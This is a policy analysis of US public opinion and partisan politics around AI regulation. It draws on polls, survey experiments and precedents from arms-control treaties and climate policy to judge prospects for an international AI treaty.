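| AI will threaten humanity's future | Cobb County Courier, December 2025 | 60% | 53% | 7 |
| AI is developing too quickly | Labow, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Public interest before innovation | Balara, May 2026 | 83% | 77% | 6 |
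| Government review before release | Miami Herald, June 2026 | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| Stricter rules | Reuters/Ipsos, autumn 2026 | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| Government has done too little | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| American leadership is very or extremely important | Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 34% | 54% | 20 |
| Coordinate with other countries | Balara, May 2026 | about 60% | about 40% | about 20 |

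These rows do not establish a trend, because each pollster asked a different question. On the four questions about rules, the gap falls from 24 points in early spring to 6 in May and then rises to 19 by autumn, but differences between the questions could explain those changes. Small gaps are also uncertain, because in a poll of 1,000 people with about 450 in each party, chance alone can move a gap by roughly 6 points either way.

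A majority of Republicans gave the more cautious answer in every row on danger and rules except the first, where exactly half did. The parties' majorities diverged, or came close to it, only on the two questions about other countries. A gap between 80% and 61% is a smaller obstacle for a politician than one between 60% and 40%, because most voters in both parties want the same thing. At 60% and 40%, a Republican who votes with the Democrats goes against most of his own supporters.

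Age can divide voters more than party does. In the Fox News poll, 88% of voters aged 65 and over put the public interest ahead of innovation, compared with 66% of those under 30. That 22-point gap is larger than the 6-point gap between the parties on the same question. Young voters, who lean Democratic, are therefore not the strongest supporters of AI regulation.

### Which party voters trust on AI

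Three polls taken within a few weeks in September 2026 differed on which party voters trust on AI. Republicans led by 2 points in the New York Times/Siena poll, within the margin of error. A few days later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a "significant advantage" for Democrats among 1,074 likely voters, 64% of whom wanted government regulation. At the end of the month, the Associated Press-NORC poll had Democrats ahead 23% to 21%, with 39% trusting neither party.

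The third poll, which allowed "neither" as an answer, helps explain why the other two disagree. Each party's share was roughly half what it was in the New York Times/Siena poll. The polls covered different groups of people, so the comparison is rough, but many people who name a party on AI seem to do so only because the pollster asks them to choose.

Issue ownership should outlast a party's bad year, and 2026 was a bad year for Republicans on nearly every issue. Democrats led on 10 of 13 issues in Strength In Numbers' *Poll* (2026), which had only just added AI to its list. Rothschild reported that AI was the only issue on which Republicans led in the New York Times/Siena poll, while they trailed by 7 points on both the economy and immigration. So a Democratic lead on AI may mostly reflect the party's general popularity, and the near tie was a relatively good result for Republicans.

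Trump's record on AI does not explain why Republicans got that result. Only 31% of adults in the Associated Press-NORC poll approved of how he was handling AI. In the Stagwell release, his approval rating was 37% on AI and 42% overall.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump on eight subjects. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. But it was far larger than the 24-point gap among the same people on whether government had done too little. The two questions differ in more than the use of politicians' names, so the names may not explain the whole difference. Still, agreeing about the policy does not stop people from taking sides over the politicians.

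### What a message about AI can change

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment on AI as a political subject. In October and early November 2024, the researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and randomly assigned each person to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician or no statement. In the optimistic statement, the politician promised new jobs and support for the technology. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. A balanced statement combined the two. Participants had to answer questions about their statement correctly before they could continue.

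Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one raised it by 4.0, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. These effects are modest. Even the largest difference, a little over 9 points between the pessimistic and optimistic statements, is about half the partisan gap on stricter rules in the Reuters/Ipsos poll.

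The pessimistic statement made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses, but it did not raise support for regulation any more than the other two statements did. All three slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education. A politician who talks about AI, in whatever tone, may therefore make people more open to policy in general without persuading them to favor a particular one.

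The researchers also offered people a choice of real petitions on Change.org. In the comparison group, 45% were willing to sign one. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced that share by about 3 points, and the pessimistic statement had no significant effect. Among those willing to sign, people who had read the optimistic or balanced statement were more likely to pick the balanced petition. Battiston and colleagues therefore conclude that politicizing AI reduces polarization.

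The study's conclusion about polarization is narrow, because it concerns how often people choose the optimistic or pessimistic petition instead of the balanced one, not the distance between parties. The messages also came from a fictitious politician with no party. Left-wing and right-wing participants did not differ significantly in their reactions, which is the more relevant result for partisan politics. The messages mostly weakened people's existing beliefs. Pessimists accounted for the whole effect of the optimistic message on demand for intervention, and optimists accounted for most of the increase in concern about jobs after the other two messages.

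The effects of framing on policy preferences had disappeared when the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later. By then Trump had won the American election and the German government had collapsed, so people had heard plenty of other political messages. Repeating a message for months, as campaigns do, might work better, though voters would also keep hearing the other side's message.

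A separate experiment with 2,142 Americans suggests that tone matters more than topic. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, varied whether people read about AI's good or bad effects on the environment. Reading about the good effects lowered support for regulation, much as the promise of new jobs had lowered demand for intervention.

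### Beliefs that already follow party lines

For *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, the political scientist Sophie Borwein and four colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how AI would affect prices, product quality, wages and jobs. They then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people by their pattern of answers. Magistro, one of the colleagues, names four groups in *Mapping the Mindsets* (2026). Complementers think AI will make workers more capable, Substituters think it will replace them, Skeptics doubt the predicted effects, and Uncertains have not made up their minds.

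People who saw AI as a threat preferred measures that delay job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and education (Dolan, 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*). These views also matched how people vote, and Borwein and her colleagues think politicians could easily exploit the division.

This survey does not contradict Battiston and colleagues' result. Borwein's team measured people's existing views, while Battiston's team measured how much people's views changed after they read an unlabeled message. Voters can start out divided by party and still respond alike to the same message.

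The survey's date suggests that the alignment is not very firm. YouGov conducted it in November 2023, the year in which Republican concern about AI exceeded Democratic concern by 13 points in Pew's figures. Less than three years later, Democrats were the more worried party. General concern is not the same as a belief about jobs, but an alignment that can reverse so quickly probably owes something to leaders and events. Substituters also favor policies associated with both parties, including taxes on automation and strict AI rules, which are more popular with Democrats, and limits on immigration, which are more popular with Republicans.

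A nanotechnology experiment published in 2009 by the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues gives another reason to doubt that early agreement will last. It involved roughly 1,800 Americans, most of whom knew little about the subject. Those who read nothing about it had similar views whether they admired free enterprise or distrusted it. Others all read the same short, balanced account of possible benefits and risks. Admirers of free enterprise then became more confident in the technology and people with egalitarian values became more worried, apparently because each group noticed the facts that suited its values.

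If AI follows that pattern, more public debate will widen the gap between the parties. Battiston and colleagues' balanced statement had nearly the opposite effect, drawing people toward the middle. Their evidence is more direct because it concerns AI, and it comes from a larger sample in three countries. But they mostly tested claims about jobs, and people of any party can fear for their jobs. A debate about government power over technology companies would more directly involve the values that divided Kahan's participants. Americans also know more about AI than Kahan's participants knew about nanotechnology. By early 2026, 78% had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, so some of the division that information can cause may already have happened.

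### Disliking the remedy, doubting the problem

Solution aversion means doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the proposed remedy. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay introduced the idea in *Solution Aversion* (2014). In one of their experiments, people read a scientific statement about how much temperatures would rise in the 21st century, paired with either government regulation of emissions or a free-market policy built on green technology.

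The forecast was the same in both versions, but only 22% of Republicans agreed with it when it came with regulation, compared with 55% when it came with the market approach. The remedy made no difference to whether Democrats believed the forecast. But liberals reacted to a text about crime much as Republicans had to the forecast. People who favored gun control thought violent home break-ins were less common when the text proposed looser gun laws as the answer.

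Solution aversion means doubting a problem because one dislikes the proposed remedy, rather than only rejecting the remedy. A Republican who thinks AI could kill everyone but opposes a new federal department has accepted the problem and may support some other remedy. Most of the AI polls show people like this. In 2025 Republicans and Democrats were equally concerned about AI, but Republicans were less supportive of regulation. Local officials from the two parties, surveyed in 2022 and 2023, expected similar effects from AI but disagreed on nearly every policy. If solution aversion had been strong, Republicans would have expressed much less concern.

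It may have grown since. Concern among conservative Republicans fell by 14 points between 2023 and 2026, as the proposed remedies became more concrete and more severe, from a safety law in California to a bill with 20-year prison terms. The drop is consistent with solution aversion, but also with conservatives following Trump or getting used to chatbots. Polls can't separate these explanations because the remedies, the political cues and the technology all changed at the same time.

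An experiment could test whether solution aversion, the tendency to doubt a problem when one dislikes the proposed remedy, applies to AI. Researchers would give everyone the same forecast about the risk of losing control of AI, but pair it with a treaty ban for some people and with private insurance or voluntary audits for others. They would then ask people how likely they think the danger is. They could test Democrats as well by pairing the forecast with a remedy such as a military program to build superintelligence before China does. The results would be especially useful to advocates of a treaty ban, who need Republicans to believe in the danger but propose international inspections to address it. If solution aversion applies to AI, their campaign could lower belief in the danger among the people they most need to convince.

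Jacobson and colleagues observed something related in state legislatures, where the policy tool in a proposal could make an uncontroversial subject partisan. But their evidence concerns support for bills, and nobody asked the legislators whether a stronger bill had made them doubt the problem.

### Few experiments on party cues or China

The experiment most relevant to partisan politics would show everyone the same AI safety bill, tell some people that Democrats support it and others that Republicans do, and measure how support changes. Experiments of this kind on AI are rare. The Institute for Family Studies came close when it randomly varied a candidate's party and position on AI, but it measured how the position affected support for the candidate, not how the party affected support for the position. The experiment in which ChatGPT became less persuasive after a warning of partisan bias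 varied the politics of a company rather than the party backing a policy.

Ordinary polls suggest that cues in a question may affect how voters answer. When pollsters named Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a question about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the parties split by 64 points. The Harvard CAPS/Harris poll found 74% support for a "bipartisan government agency" to regulate AI. The word "bipartisan" may have reassured voters by suggesting an agency that neither party could use against the other. Conservative critics of the Sanders–Casar bill say it would not give them such an agency. None of these polls randomly varied the cue, so they can't show how many people it influenced.

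Evidence on the effect of mentioning China is just as limited. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports a 2018 experiment that tested several short messages about an arms race between the two countries. Most barely changed people's preferences, but a message warning of the risks of such a race reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%. The experiment took place long before most people had used a chatbot, and it concerned military spending rather than safety rules. Still, it suggests that talk of a race can reduce support for the policies it is meant to promote if someone also describes the risks.

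No comparable experiment appears to have measured how much a warning about China reduces Republican support for policies such as mandatory testing. Politicians constantly repeat the argument that the US is in a race with China, but its effect on voters is still mostly a guess. Greta Joynes, the Republican lobbyist, thought the argument had failed in the 2026 campaign, but many other things went wrong for her party in that election.

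### The same questions in other countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, compared opinion in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. Each proposal aimed either to protect people or to promote innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Each person judged nine pairs, three each on AI at work, in policing and in war. Because the researchers combined the features at random, they could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

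People chose proposals aimed at safety roughly 56% of the time, compared with 44% for those aimed at innovation. Their preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as strong. So in other countries too, people agree more about the purpose of AI rules than about who should make them. Americans had one of the clearest preferences for safety, and they also wanted governments rather than firms to write the rules.

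The researchers had expected people on the left to favor government rules more, but ideology made no difference. American voters could still divide by party. The study measured ideology through opinions on income equality, public ownership and the role of government, and it combined all seven countries, so a division specific to the United States could have disappeared in the average. People willing to give up some national sovereignty to solve global problems were more supportive of international rules on AI. In America that attitude correlates with party, which is consistent with the Fox News result on coordination.

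*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), which draws on a survey about European Union rules, estimates that 95.4% of left-leaning and 87.2% of right-leaning respondents supported AI regulation. This gap of about 8 points is smaller than most American gaps on rules, but the question was easier to agree with than one about stricter rules. As in the United States, young people were less demanding. Among those aged 14 to 29, 70.7% considered current regulation appropriate, compared with 40.9% of all respondents.

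Lundgren and Tallberg argue that American policy, which stresses innovation and self-regulation, is the least consistent with what citizens want, including American citizens. But their respondents didn't have to give up anything to choose safety, and weren't told that a rival might gain from it. People with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs favored safety less strongly than others. Since most politicians and their advisers come from that group, this may be one reason policy differs from public opinion.

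People in five of the seven countries preferred international rules to national ones. Americans had no clear preference, and people in China preferred national rules. A treaty ban would need the support of the US and Chinese governments more than that of any others.

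## What arms control and climate policy show about winning both parties

Voters in both parties may support a treaty on AI, but a president can ratify one only if two-thirds of the senators present consent, or 67 if all 100 vote. From January 2027 Democrats will hold 56 seats, including independents who caucus with them, and Republicans 44, according to CBS News' *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election* (2026). If all 56 voted for a treaty ban, it would still need 11 Republicans, a quarter of the party's senators.

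That Senate will sit until January 3, 2029, and President Trump's term ends 17 days later. So in practice the count applies only to a treaty that Trump submits, because his successor would face a Senate partly elected in 2028.

### Ways around the two-thirds rule

A president can instead ask both chambers to approve an international agreement as ordinary legislation. Richard Nixon did this in 1972 with a five-year limit on Soviet and American missiles, which passed the Senate by 88 to 2 and the House by 329 to 7. This method would lower the number of Republican senators needed from 11 to four, enough to end debate, but would also require a House majority.

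A president can also make some agreements without a vote. Such an agreement could set up a hotline or an exchange of information between governments, but it could not by itself make it a crime for a company to train a model. Even a treaty would almost certainly need a separate statute to do that, so a treaty ban with prison terms would still have to get through both chambers.

If a president makes an agreement without a vote in Congress, a later president can leave it with an announcement. Barack Obama avoided a ratification vote on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and Trump left the deal in 2018. In *No, Trump can’t count on a hawk’s advantage in making peace* (2018), the political scientists Kreps, Saunders and Schultz give this as the main drawback of avoiding Congress, since the other party has no stake in the agreement's survival.

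Treaties are less secure than the two-thirds rule suggests. Presidents have withdrawn from several without asking the Senate, and the Supreme Court declined to stop Jimmy Carter when he ended a defense treaty with Taiwan. In 2023, Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but no court has tested that law.

A statute is the hardest of these to undo, because repealing it takes both chambers of Congress and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A president who opposes it can still weaken it by enforcing it weakly. If Congress passed a domestic ban alongside an international agreement, a later president could abandon the agreement while the ban stayed in force, so that it restricted American companies but not Chinese ones. People who argue that the US must race China would object to that,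 so they might want the ban to lapse if China left the agreement.

Until 2029, any of these laws would also need Trump's approval. "I'll become Mr. Veto," he said before the midterms, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), though he added that "at some point we'll probably make deals."

### Four votes in the Senate

The table compares three arms control votes with the Senate's vote on a climate resolution. The party figures for 1988 and 1999 come from Kreps, Saunders and Schultz's *The Ratification Premium* (2018), and those for 2010 come from the Arms Control Association's *Senate Approves New START*. Percentages are of senators who voted.

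| Vote | President | Result | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1988 | Reagan, R | Approved 93–5 | 98% | 91% |
| Byrd–Hagel climate resolution, 1997 | Clinton, D | Adopted 95–0 | 100% | 100% |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1999 | Clinton, D | Rejected 48–51 | 100% | 7% |
| New START, 2010 | Obama, D | Approved 71–26 | 100% | 33% |

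If the 44 Republicans in the new Senate split as they did in 2010, about 15 would vote yes, and a treaty that every Democrat supported would pass with 71 votes. If they split as they did in 1999, three would vote yes, and it would fail with 59.

The INF Treaty abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Ronald Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", so his critics could not easily accuse him of being soft on it. Mikhail Gorbachev's popularity also helped. When the Soviet leader came to Washington to sign, twice as many Americans viewed him favorably as unfavorably, according to *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien 2025). The treaty let Soviet inspectors watch the gates of a missile plant in Utah for years, and 91% of the Republican senators who voted on it approved it. It is the best precedent for letting foreign inspectors into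 American data centers, although Trump withdrew from it in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating.

Bill Clinton signed the test-ban treaty in 1996. Republican critics doubted that anyone could detect very small tests, and argued that the United States might someday need to test its own aging weapons. Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona gathered votes against the treaty before the Republican leadership agreed to a quick debate. Polls showed that a large majority of Americans supported a test ban, but few senators feared losing their seats over it. The Senate rejected the treaty eight months after Clinton's impeachment trial, when many Republicans did not want to give him a victory. Bower (2008) notes that people considered the rejection the worst foreign policy defeat of his presidency.

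New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, was a modest treaty that nearly failed. To win over Republican Senator Jon Kyl, who wanted more money for nuclear weapons, Obama promised about $85 billion over a decade to modernize them. After Republicans gained six Senate seats in November 2010, a Senate aide said "the price for New START just went up". Kyl still opposed the treaty. Obama did not withdraw the money, and he promised in writing that the treaty would not limit missile defense. Military leaders endorsed the treaty, as did secretaries of state from earlier Republican administrations. Lamar Alexander, a member of the Republican leadership, announced his support on December 21, and five more Republicans quickly followed.

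Physics Today credited a classified weekend briefing with settling the matter. All these steps came within a few weeks, so nobody can say which won the most votes. Concessions did not always win votes. John McCain voted no even after the Senate accepted his amendment on missile defense. Three senators did not vote, according to Senate Democrats' *Senate Roll Call Vote #00298*, so 65 votes would have been enough.

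Senators Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, wrote their resolution five months before the Kyoto climate talks. It opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that required rich countries to limit emissions without requiring developing countries to do so in the same period. China counted as a developing country. Byrd's state mined coal, and unions feared that factories would move to countries without emissions limits. Some supporters of a climate treaty also voted for the resolution, hoping it would help American negotiators get more from other countries. The resolution was not binding, but Clinton never submitted the Kyoto Protocol to the Senate.

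The race argument resembles Byrd and Hagel's first condition. A treaty ban that bound China from the start would meet that condition, but the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would not. Their second condition would be harder to meet, because any long halt in AI development would have economic costs.

### The price a dove pays

Political scientists have long argued that hawks (leaders who favor confrontation) can make peace more easily than doves (leaders who favor compromise). Nixon, a hawk, did so when he went to China in 1972. Kreps and colleagues used a mathematical model and four case studies to examine what a dove must give up to do the same.

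In the model, each politician weighs spending at home against an advantage over a rival country. If the country spends a share *m* of its resources on the military and the rival spends *f*, the politician's satisfaction is

(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *f*),

where *g* is the value the politician places on the advantage. Hawks have a high *g*. Suppose both countries now spend 10%. A politician with *g* = 0.9 would ideally spend 20%, and one with *g* = 0.225 only 5%. The second would therefore cut military spending even if the rival kept all its weapons.

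Most senators know less than the president about whether the rival will keep its word. When a hawkish president proposes arms cuts, they can infer that the rival is trustworthy, because a hawk would not otherwise want a deal, but they learn little when a dove proposes the same cuts. A dovish president can reassure them by winning over a well-informed, hawkish senator, who may ask for something in return. Kreps and colleagues call this extra concession the ratification premium. Other senators can still learn something from the endorsement even when they know that the president made a concession to get it, because the hawk would have demanded much more to endorse an unsafe deal.

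The case studies compare two Republican presidents with two Democrats. To win support for SALT I in 1972, Nixon promised new submarines and bombers that his administration had already planned to build. Carter had to bargain over SALT II with Senator Sam Nunn, a hawkish Democrat who wanted the defense budget to grow by 4 or 5% instead of 3%. Carter had conceded about 4% by mid-December 1979, but two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and he gave up on ratification. George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia passed the Senate unanimously, although it had no verification system of its own. Obama had to make concessions to get New START ratified, although it was broadly similar to Bush's treaty.

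Four cases cannot prove the model, and hawkishness is hard to tell apart from partisanship. A Republican who distrusted Obama's judgment and one who wanted to embarrass him would have voted the same way. Kreps and colleagues also found that Democratic presidents' treaties had not failed significantly more often than Republican presidents' treaties, which supports their view that doves can win ratification but must concede more to get it. The concessions they need to make grow as the parties become more polarized.

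A survey experiment offers more direct evidence about voters. In spring 2017, Mattes and Weeks (2018) told 1,200 Americans about an imaginary president in 2027 who was either a hawk or a dove. Some read that the president had withdrawn troops and canceled exercises in the Arctic to improve relations with China. These concessions raised disapproval by 35 points for a dove and 12 for a hawk, compared with doing nothing. If China responded well, the hawk gained popularity, while the dove was still less popular than before. However, the experiment measured approval of an imaginary president, and participants heard no opposing campaign.

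Mattes and Weeks (2022), in *Reacting to the Olive Branch*, argue that a rival may receive a hawk's friendly gesture less well than a dove's, which could offset the hawk's advantage at home. Goldfien thinks the most promising pairing is a hawk who answers to voters and a dove who does not. His two cases are Reagan with Gorbachev and Israel's Menachem Begin with Egypt's Anwar Sadat. On that view, an AI agreement would depend as much on whether China's leader wanted one as on who was US president.

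### Could Trump make a deal?

Nobody could easily accuse Trump of wanting to slow American AI for its own sake. If he announced that an agreement with China had become necessary, many Republicans who now repeat the race argument would probably follow him, and winning 11 senators would not seem hard. He would also take an issue away from Democrats, but most of them would find it hard to vote against something they had asked for.

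But a hawk has to be willing to make concessions. In the model, no treaty is possible if the most a president would give up is less than the least the rival would accept. Trump calls an AI takeover a hoax and has said he did not want to cooperate with China because the United States is ahead. As long as he holds these views, he has little reason to offer anything. Kreps and colleagues raised a similar doubt in 2018 about his talks with North Korea, which ended without a disarmament agreement. His approval of H200 chip sales has also made hawks in his party think he is too soft on China, so his endorsement might reassure them less than Reagan's did.

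A Democratic president elected in 2028 would have to offer hawks enough to win their support. Obama was able to offer them more spending on weapons that his arms control treaty did not limit. For AI, the equivalent might be money for chip factories, missile defense or military AI below the treaty's limits. Tighter export controls would appeal to hawks more, but could drive China away from the agreement.

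Arms control also involves few organized interests, and Kreps and colleagues give this as a reason to be careful about applying their result elsewhere. A treaty ban would threaten some of the world's richest companies, and a president might have to win over senators whose campaigns had benefited from the industry's money.

### How climate policy divided the parties

Climate policy at first had support from both parties. George H. W. Bush promised to fight the greenhouse effect in his 1988 campaign, and in 1992 the Senate approved the UN climate convention, which set no binding limits on emissions, without a recorded vote. In 1997 Gallup found that about half of each party's supporters thought global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans did.

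Republican support for climate bills in Congress then fell. In 2003, six Republican senators voted for a bill to limit emissions, which failed 43 to 55. In 2009, eight House Republicans helped pass a similar bill 219 to 212, but the Senate never voted on it. The climate spending law of 2022 passed with no Republican votes.

Industry campaigns were one cause. Before Kyoto, business groups spent about $13 million on advertisements opposing the treaty, with the slogan "It's not global, and it won't work." Fossil fuel companies and their allies also funded conservative research groups that questioned the science. These campaigns help explain why the treaty had so little support in the Senate, but they don't explain on their own why the parties later split, since every Democrat who voted in 1997 had backed the Byrd-Hagel resolution.

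Party leaders were another cause. Al Gore, Clinton's vice president and then the Democratic candidate for president, became the best-known voice on climate change. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula argue that Republican voters turned against climate science partly in reaction to Democratic politicians, who appeared often in news coverage of the subject. A party's supporters can therefore respond to the other party's cues by rejecting what it favors.

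Many Republicans also disliked the remedies, which meant higher energy prices, new federal rules and international limits. Psychologists have shown that disliking a remedy can lead people to doubt the problem. But Republicans disliked regulation in 1990 too, yet most of them voted for a law to cut acid rain by capping emissions and letting companies trade permits. Bush, a Republican, had proposed it. In 2009 nearly all House Republicans voted against a similar system for greenhouse gases, which a Democratic president supported. The second bill would have cost far more and covered most of the economy, so the comparison is not exact. Still, it suggests that a dislike of regulation becomes a party position more easily when the other party's leaders propose the rules.

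### Where AI resembles climate policy

Many of the conditions that made climate policy partisan are also present for AI. Opponents say American restraint is pointless without China. The strongest remedies involve federal power and international limits, which many conservatives dislike on any subject. A wealthy industry is campaigning against strict rules, and Trump has told his supporters that AI warnings are just like climate warnings. If Sanders becomes as closely identified with AI as Gore was with climate, his support could lose the treaty ban some Republican votes even as it makes the idea better known.

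Unlike oil executives, several leading AI executives have warned that their product might kill everyone, and some of their companies support binding rules. These warnings and this support make it harder to dismiss the danger as a left-wing invention, though critics can call both marketing or an attempt to keep out competitors. Republican voters also support AI rules more than the party's climate record would suggest, and many right-wing populists distrust AI companies.

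Limits on frontier AI would directly restrict a handful of developers, whereas climate policy affects almost everyone who drives a car or heats a home. In that way AI looks more like the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A few companies made most of those chemicals, and in 1988 the Senate voted 83 to 0 to approve a treaty limiting them, which Reagan supported. But those companies could develop and sell substitutes, while a company that stops trying to build superintelligence has nothing equally valuable to sell instead. Businesses that rely on models continuing to improve would also be worse off.

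An incomplete agreement also helps less with superintelligence than with the climate. Emissions cuts by half the world still reduce warming, but if half the world stops trying to build superintelligence, the other half may still build it. Advocates of a treaty ban therefore need broader and faster agreement than climate negotiators did. They also have weaker evidence for their central claim. Scientists could measure carbon dioxide and rising temperatures in the 1990s, but nobody can yet measure how likely a future system is to escape human control.

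### Whom should safety advocates court?

Some AI safety advocates conclude from climate policy that their movement should stay strictly nonpartisan. They argue that climate activists gave skeptical conservatives the impression that concern about warming came with a whole set of left-wing positions. They therefore want people who think AI could end humanity to speak publicly about AI but not about housing, immigration or the Middle East. This requires little sacrifice and keeps support from both parties possible. But remedies such as a treaty or a federal licensing agency are political even if advocates avoid other causes, and opponents will give the movement a party label if they find one useful, as Trump did with Anthropic.

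Others would put more effort into persuading conservatives. A treaty needs Republican votes in the Senate, and Trump will decide which bills to sign until 2029. Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Ron DeSantis have shown that a Republican can oppose the AI industry and remain in good standing with conservative voters. But advocates who adopt the language of national strength to win a hearing risk strengthening the case for faster AI development. For example, hawks and safety advocates can agree on chip controls and then disagree about whether to use the lead those controls protect.

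A third group would rather ally openly with the left, which already wants to regulate technology companies and has unions, local organizers and a new majority in Congress. Its members think years of trying to look neutral led safety-minded people to trust AI companies too much, and even to work for them. They say the left would have offered those people allies who distrusted the profit motive from the start. Critics reply that much of the left regards AI as overhyped and cares more about jobs, deepfakes and corporate power than about extinction. Those allies might accept a bill that dealt only with their own concerns. And if Republican voters do react against Democratic cues, an open alliance could make it harder to find 11 Republican senators.

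The best strategy depends partly on the policy advocates want. Democrats can pass laws in the states they control and hold hearings in Congress without any Republicans, so an alliance with the left can achieve a good deal, but it cannot produce a treaty. Separate organizations could approach each party, but Trump's allies already describe AI safety groups as one network, and a group's Republican contacts will read what its progressive partners say.

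### The UN call and the Paris Call

Diplomacy continued in November 2026 without Senate action. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, The Next Web reported. The signers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and warnings to one another about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limit on risk.

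Two weeks later President Emmanuel Macron of France said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He also proposed requiring companies to accept its principles before selling in a country. That could affect American companies without a Senate vote, since few would want to give up the European market. It would also give Republicans a concrete example of foreigners regulating American AI.

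Macron was speaking by video to a summit in Barbados on November 23, where UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Guterres wanted independent oversight to back it. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he also hoped countries would adopt comparable safety assessments and common terms, share lessons from serious incidents and learn to test AI for themselves. These proposals would not ban building superintelligence.

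A president could join such a framework without the Senate if it created no binding obligations, and a successor could leave it just as easily. Trump is unlikely to join. He had denounced international control of AI at the UN two months earlier and had then chosen an accord with American companies. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes that accord as mainly self-regulation. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

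The United States and China have reached only modest agreements with each other on AI. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up the channel for AI incidents. Arms control also began with small steps. In June 1963 Washington and Moscow agreed to install a hotline, and that September the Senate approved a limited ban on nuclear tests by 80 to 19. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the year before, and nothing comparable has happened with AI.
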